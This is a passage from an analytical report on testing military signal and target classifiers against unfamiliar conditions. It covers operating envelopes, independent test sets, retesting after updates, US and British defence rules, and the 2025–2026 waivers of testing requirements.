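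Range trials add real terrain and the movement of a real aircraft or drone, but they also add new ways to fail that have nothing to do with the classifier. A drone can miss because its battery failed, its processor overheated or its data link dropped, even if the classifier labelled every image correctly. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, tested two models of attack drone in Alaska while jamming their signals. According to Defense News, one repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, while the other flew past its target and burned on impact. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects, said it was too early to diagnose the cause, and mentioned jamming and software bugs, so the trial is not evidence that a classifier failed to generalise.

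Testers can separate these causes if they save the raw sensor data and replay them through the same version of the classifier:

- If the classifier gives a wrong label to a complete recording, the classifier is at fault.
- If it gives the right label, the fault lies elsewhere, for instance in the link that should have delivered the label.
- If the recording is missing or corrupted, the trial provides no evidence about the classifier.

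Jamming causes a covariate shift when it reaches the classifier's own antenna, but a jammer that blocks satellite navigation leaves the classifier's input unchanged.

In an operational test, the people who will use the system carry out realistic missions with it. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside its expected limits, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time. Testers should include some unfamiliar emitters without warning the crew. A crew may ignore a correct "unknown" label or trust a wrong identification, and testers can't predict which from a laboratory score. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

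### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions within which testers have shown a system to work. For an airborne radar classifier, it might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Two tested models | Any other model |
| Signal strength | At least 100 times the noise | Weaker signals |
| Terrain | Desert and farmland | Mountains, cities and coasts |
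| Emitters | 50 known radar types in recorded modes | New types and unrecorded modes |
| Network | The tested version | Any retrained version |

The system can check some of these limits itself. It can measure signal strength and look up its position on a map, then mark or withhold a label when it is outside the envelope. It can't reliably check the limit on emitters, because a new mode may closely resemble a recorded one.

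The envelope is useful for a decision only if testers also estimate how often signals will fall outside it. If the error rate inside is at most 2 per cent, but 5 per cent of signals fall outside undetected, the overall error rate could be as high as 6.9 per cent. Testers can reduce that 5 per cent by widening the envelope, but they have to test the new conditions in combination.

A classifier shown to work in only a narrow range of conditions may be good enough for a cautious first use. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, argues that the service should match its stress tests to the level of safety required and start where the stakes are low. His example is a new fuel-planning tool, which should not be first used on a flight across an ocean. Similarly, a classifier could spend its first months labelling signals alongside the existing threat library, without being able to trigger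 jamming or weapons.

### What the US manual requires

The manual focuses on supervised learning, the kind of training that produces signal classifiers, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It distinguishes four data sets:

| Data set | Relation to the training data | Shared with developers? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | Yes | Fitting the model |
| Validation | Same population | Yes | Tuning its settings |
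| Test | May be the same population | Yes | Assessing the finished model |
| Independent test | No example in common | No | Assessing operational performance |

The independent test set matters most for unfamiliar signals. It must represent operational conditions and include out-of-distribution examples, so testers can see how the model copes with changing surroundings. The manual also tells testers to consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, a problem D'Amour and colleagues measured. Tests of survivability and lethality must include deliberate attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data.

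These rules are stricter than ordinary practice in machine learning, but they still allow leakage. Different pulses from one recording could end up in both the training set and the independent set, even though the sets have "no example in common". The requirement for out-of-distribution examples could close this gap, but the manual does not specify how many there must be, how they must differ or what score is good enough. A programme that adds noise to some familiar pulses could claim to comply, and so could one that withholds five receivers and ten radar types.

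The manual does suggest two measurements that would expose the difference: how much the test set differs from the training set, and how closely the test set matches the environment where the system will operate. Testers can make the second measurement only if somebody has recorded that environment.

Testers also need access to the developer's work. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that many research methods for testing AI are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Without the training data, for example, a government tester cannot know which receivers the network was not trained on. The manual therefore tells programme managers to give testers the training data and the model's specifications, and tells testers to help write the contracts that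 secure this access.

### Monitoring and retesting

The manual extends testing beyond fielding. The programme manager has to define what will trigger new tests. Testers have to support timely detection of drift, automatic alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version if the new one performs badly. Their plans must state how often developers retrain the model and which tests follow. The independent test set should grow over time so that testers can include newly identified threats.

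An average score is a poor basis for approving an update. Suppose that testers run the old and new versions of a classifier on the same 10,000 recordings:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,500 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 100 |

Suppose an updated classifier corrects 250 of the old version's mistakes but makes 150 new ones, raising overall accuracy from 96.5 to 97.5 per cent. If 120 of the new mistakes are on one missile radar with 200 recordings, and none of the corrections are, accuracy on that radar has fallen by 60 percentage points, but a tester who looks only at overall accuracy would approve the update.

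Programmes should also retest a classifier after changes outside the network, such as a new antenna or a move to another region. The manual calls for planning for new sensors, new data and a rapidly changing threat, but lets each programme choose its own triggers for retesting. A sensible minimum would be to retest a classifier after any departure from the stated envelope.

### Autonomous weapons and the rules in force

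A second US document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), applies when a classifier's label helps a weapon choose its target. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It probably would not cover a warning receiver that only informs its crew. According to an extract in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, one condition is that the weapon has demonstrated appropriate performance "under realistic conditions". How well this condition tests a signal classifier depends largely on whether "realistic" includes threats that the developers had not recorded.

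The directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises a clause that lets high-level officials waive this review "in cases of urgent military need". It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review under the directive's earlier version. The review may therefore have had little effect on classifiers so far.

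The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, listed it with no changes since December 2024. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the January 2023 version in mid-August, but a new one may have replaced it since, as the update was due by 3 September.

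Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into rules for programmes. The reliability principle requires a system to perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry to keep testing those limits as the system learns or moves to a new setting. This resembles an operating envelope that expires when conditions change.

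### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the US armed forces. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to do it, according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The director must approve any exception to the manual for programmes on the list, so a programme removed from the list loses this outside check. The services' own test agencies still have to follow the manual.

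The cuts reduced an already limited capacity. In 2023, a National Academies committee that had studied AI testing for the Air Force recommended that the service appoint a senior official to champion such testing.

In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that Congress has not written into law. Federal law requires operational tests of major weapon programmes before full-rate production, so the board can't waive those tests. But the rule that testers must withhold an independent data set with out-of-distribution examples comes from a departmental manual, so it appears that the board can waive it. War on the Rocks does not name any signal classifier for which the board has waived tests. Much of its criticism concerns large generative models, which the manual does not cover. The strategy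 calls for the military to adopt these models within 30 days of their release.

Hegseth then issued guidance on counter-drone systems, many of which rely on signal classifiers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo he signed on 28 September 2026 tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials are to grant interim or conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. If another service or agency has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use that organization's documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected version.

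Reusing earlier test results makes sense for properties that stay the same from site to site, such as whether a launcher is safe to handle. It is riskier for a classifier, whose accuracy depends partly on the site. A drone detector that worked at a desert base may fail at a port, even against the same drones, because the echoes and other transmitters there are different. Officials could accept the earlier result and add a short test of the detector on signals from friendly drones and ordinary radio traffic recorded at the new site.

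### The cost of delay and the cost of waivers

People who want faster approval can point to harm from delay. Jet-powered drones were rare over Ukraine in 2025 and common by August 2026, so a classifier that entered an 18-month approval process in early 2025 would have faced a different mix of drones by the time it was approved. Chris Bonzagni, a former manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, helped set up a Pentagon scheme for approving commercial drones and now considers it a failed attempt to get cheap drones to troops. Defense News reports that the scheme's policies held back innovation because companies had to prove compliance again after every hardware or software upgrade. A similar rule for classifiers would discourage developers from retraining them.

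The argument against waivers is that nobody knows how an untested classifier fails. War on the Rocks adds that operators learn to distrust such systems and bypass them, so hasty fielding may not even speed up adoption. It also notes that the public evidence is old. In tests from 2024, Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images, identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures do not separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions, and Maven may have improved since.

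A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose an old classifier misses 30 per cent of missile radars, and a new one has an 80 per cent chance of working in the field. The new one will miss 5 per cent of radars if it works and 60 per cent if it does not. The table gives the expected share of radars missed over the next 180 days, assuming that radars appear at a steady rate and that a test always shows correctly whether the new classifier works.

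| Decision | Radars missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Keep the old classifier | 30.0 |
| Field the new one at once | 16.0 |
| Test for 30 days, then field it if it works | 13.3 |
| Test for 90 days, then field it if it works | 20.0 |
| Field it at once, withdraw it after 30 days if it fails | 11.0 |

In this case, a test is worth waiting for if it takes less than 54 days. The best option is to field the classifier immediately and withdraw it if it fails, but this works only if somebody notices the failure within 30 days. Because a missed radar raises no alarm, the first sign of failure may be the loss of an aircraft.

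The result also depends on the 80 per cent probability, which is a guess until somebody tests the classifier. At 50 per cent, fielding it at once would mean missing 32.5 per cent of radars, more than with the old classifier, while testing it for 30 days first would reduce that to 19.6 per cent. Fingerprinting networks and radar-image classifiers have often lost most of their accuracy in a new setting, so a high probability needs justification. The calculation includes only missed radars, so the case for testing first is stronger if a false alarm could lead a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft.

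Much of the delay comes from approvals that have little to do with measuring accuracy. War on the Rocks reports that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Hegseth's counter-drone memo also deals mainly with network authorisations, radio spectrum, weapons safety and legal reviews. Running a classifier on 10,000 withheld recordings can take seconds. Collecting and labelling the recordings takes longer, but testers can do that before a new classifier arrives and reuse the recordings for the next one. If they already have such a collection, waiving the independent test would save little time. If they don't, a conditional approval limited to a narrow set of operating conditions is easier to defend than a long delay or a full waiver.

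### The Army's target recognition trials

Public announcements give little information about unfamiliar conditions, as in the case of the US Army's aided target recognition software, which finds possible targets in images for a soldier to assess. In autumn 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, had tested the software with an operational unit. The center adapted it for drone missions and used soldiers' feedback to refine it.

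The report gives no accuracy figures and does not describe the targets or the terrain. Because the center was changing the software in response to the unit's experience, the exercise was closer to development than to an independent test. A good result with that unit would be weak evidence of how the software would perform for another unit in another place.

According to the report, the C5ISR Center is combining the software with a program that coordinates groups of drones, to assess how well it works across them. The Army then plans a live flight test with its Aviation and Missile Center at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains its models on images from a range of environments so that they can spot hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. This approach is reasonable, since more varied training data helped in the radio experiments, but the description of the training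 doesn't show how well the models perform.

If the training images include Yuma's desert and the vehicles used in the test, the Yuma flight will mainly test whether the software works on a moving drone. To learn how it handles unfamiliar conditions, the Army would have to withhold some vehicle types, camouflage patterns or viewing angles from training, and publish the results for them separately. Even then, success in the Arizona desert would not show that the software works in a forest or a snowfield.
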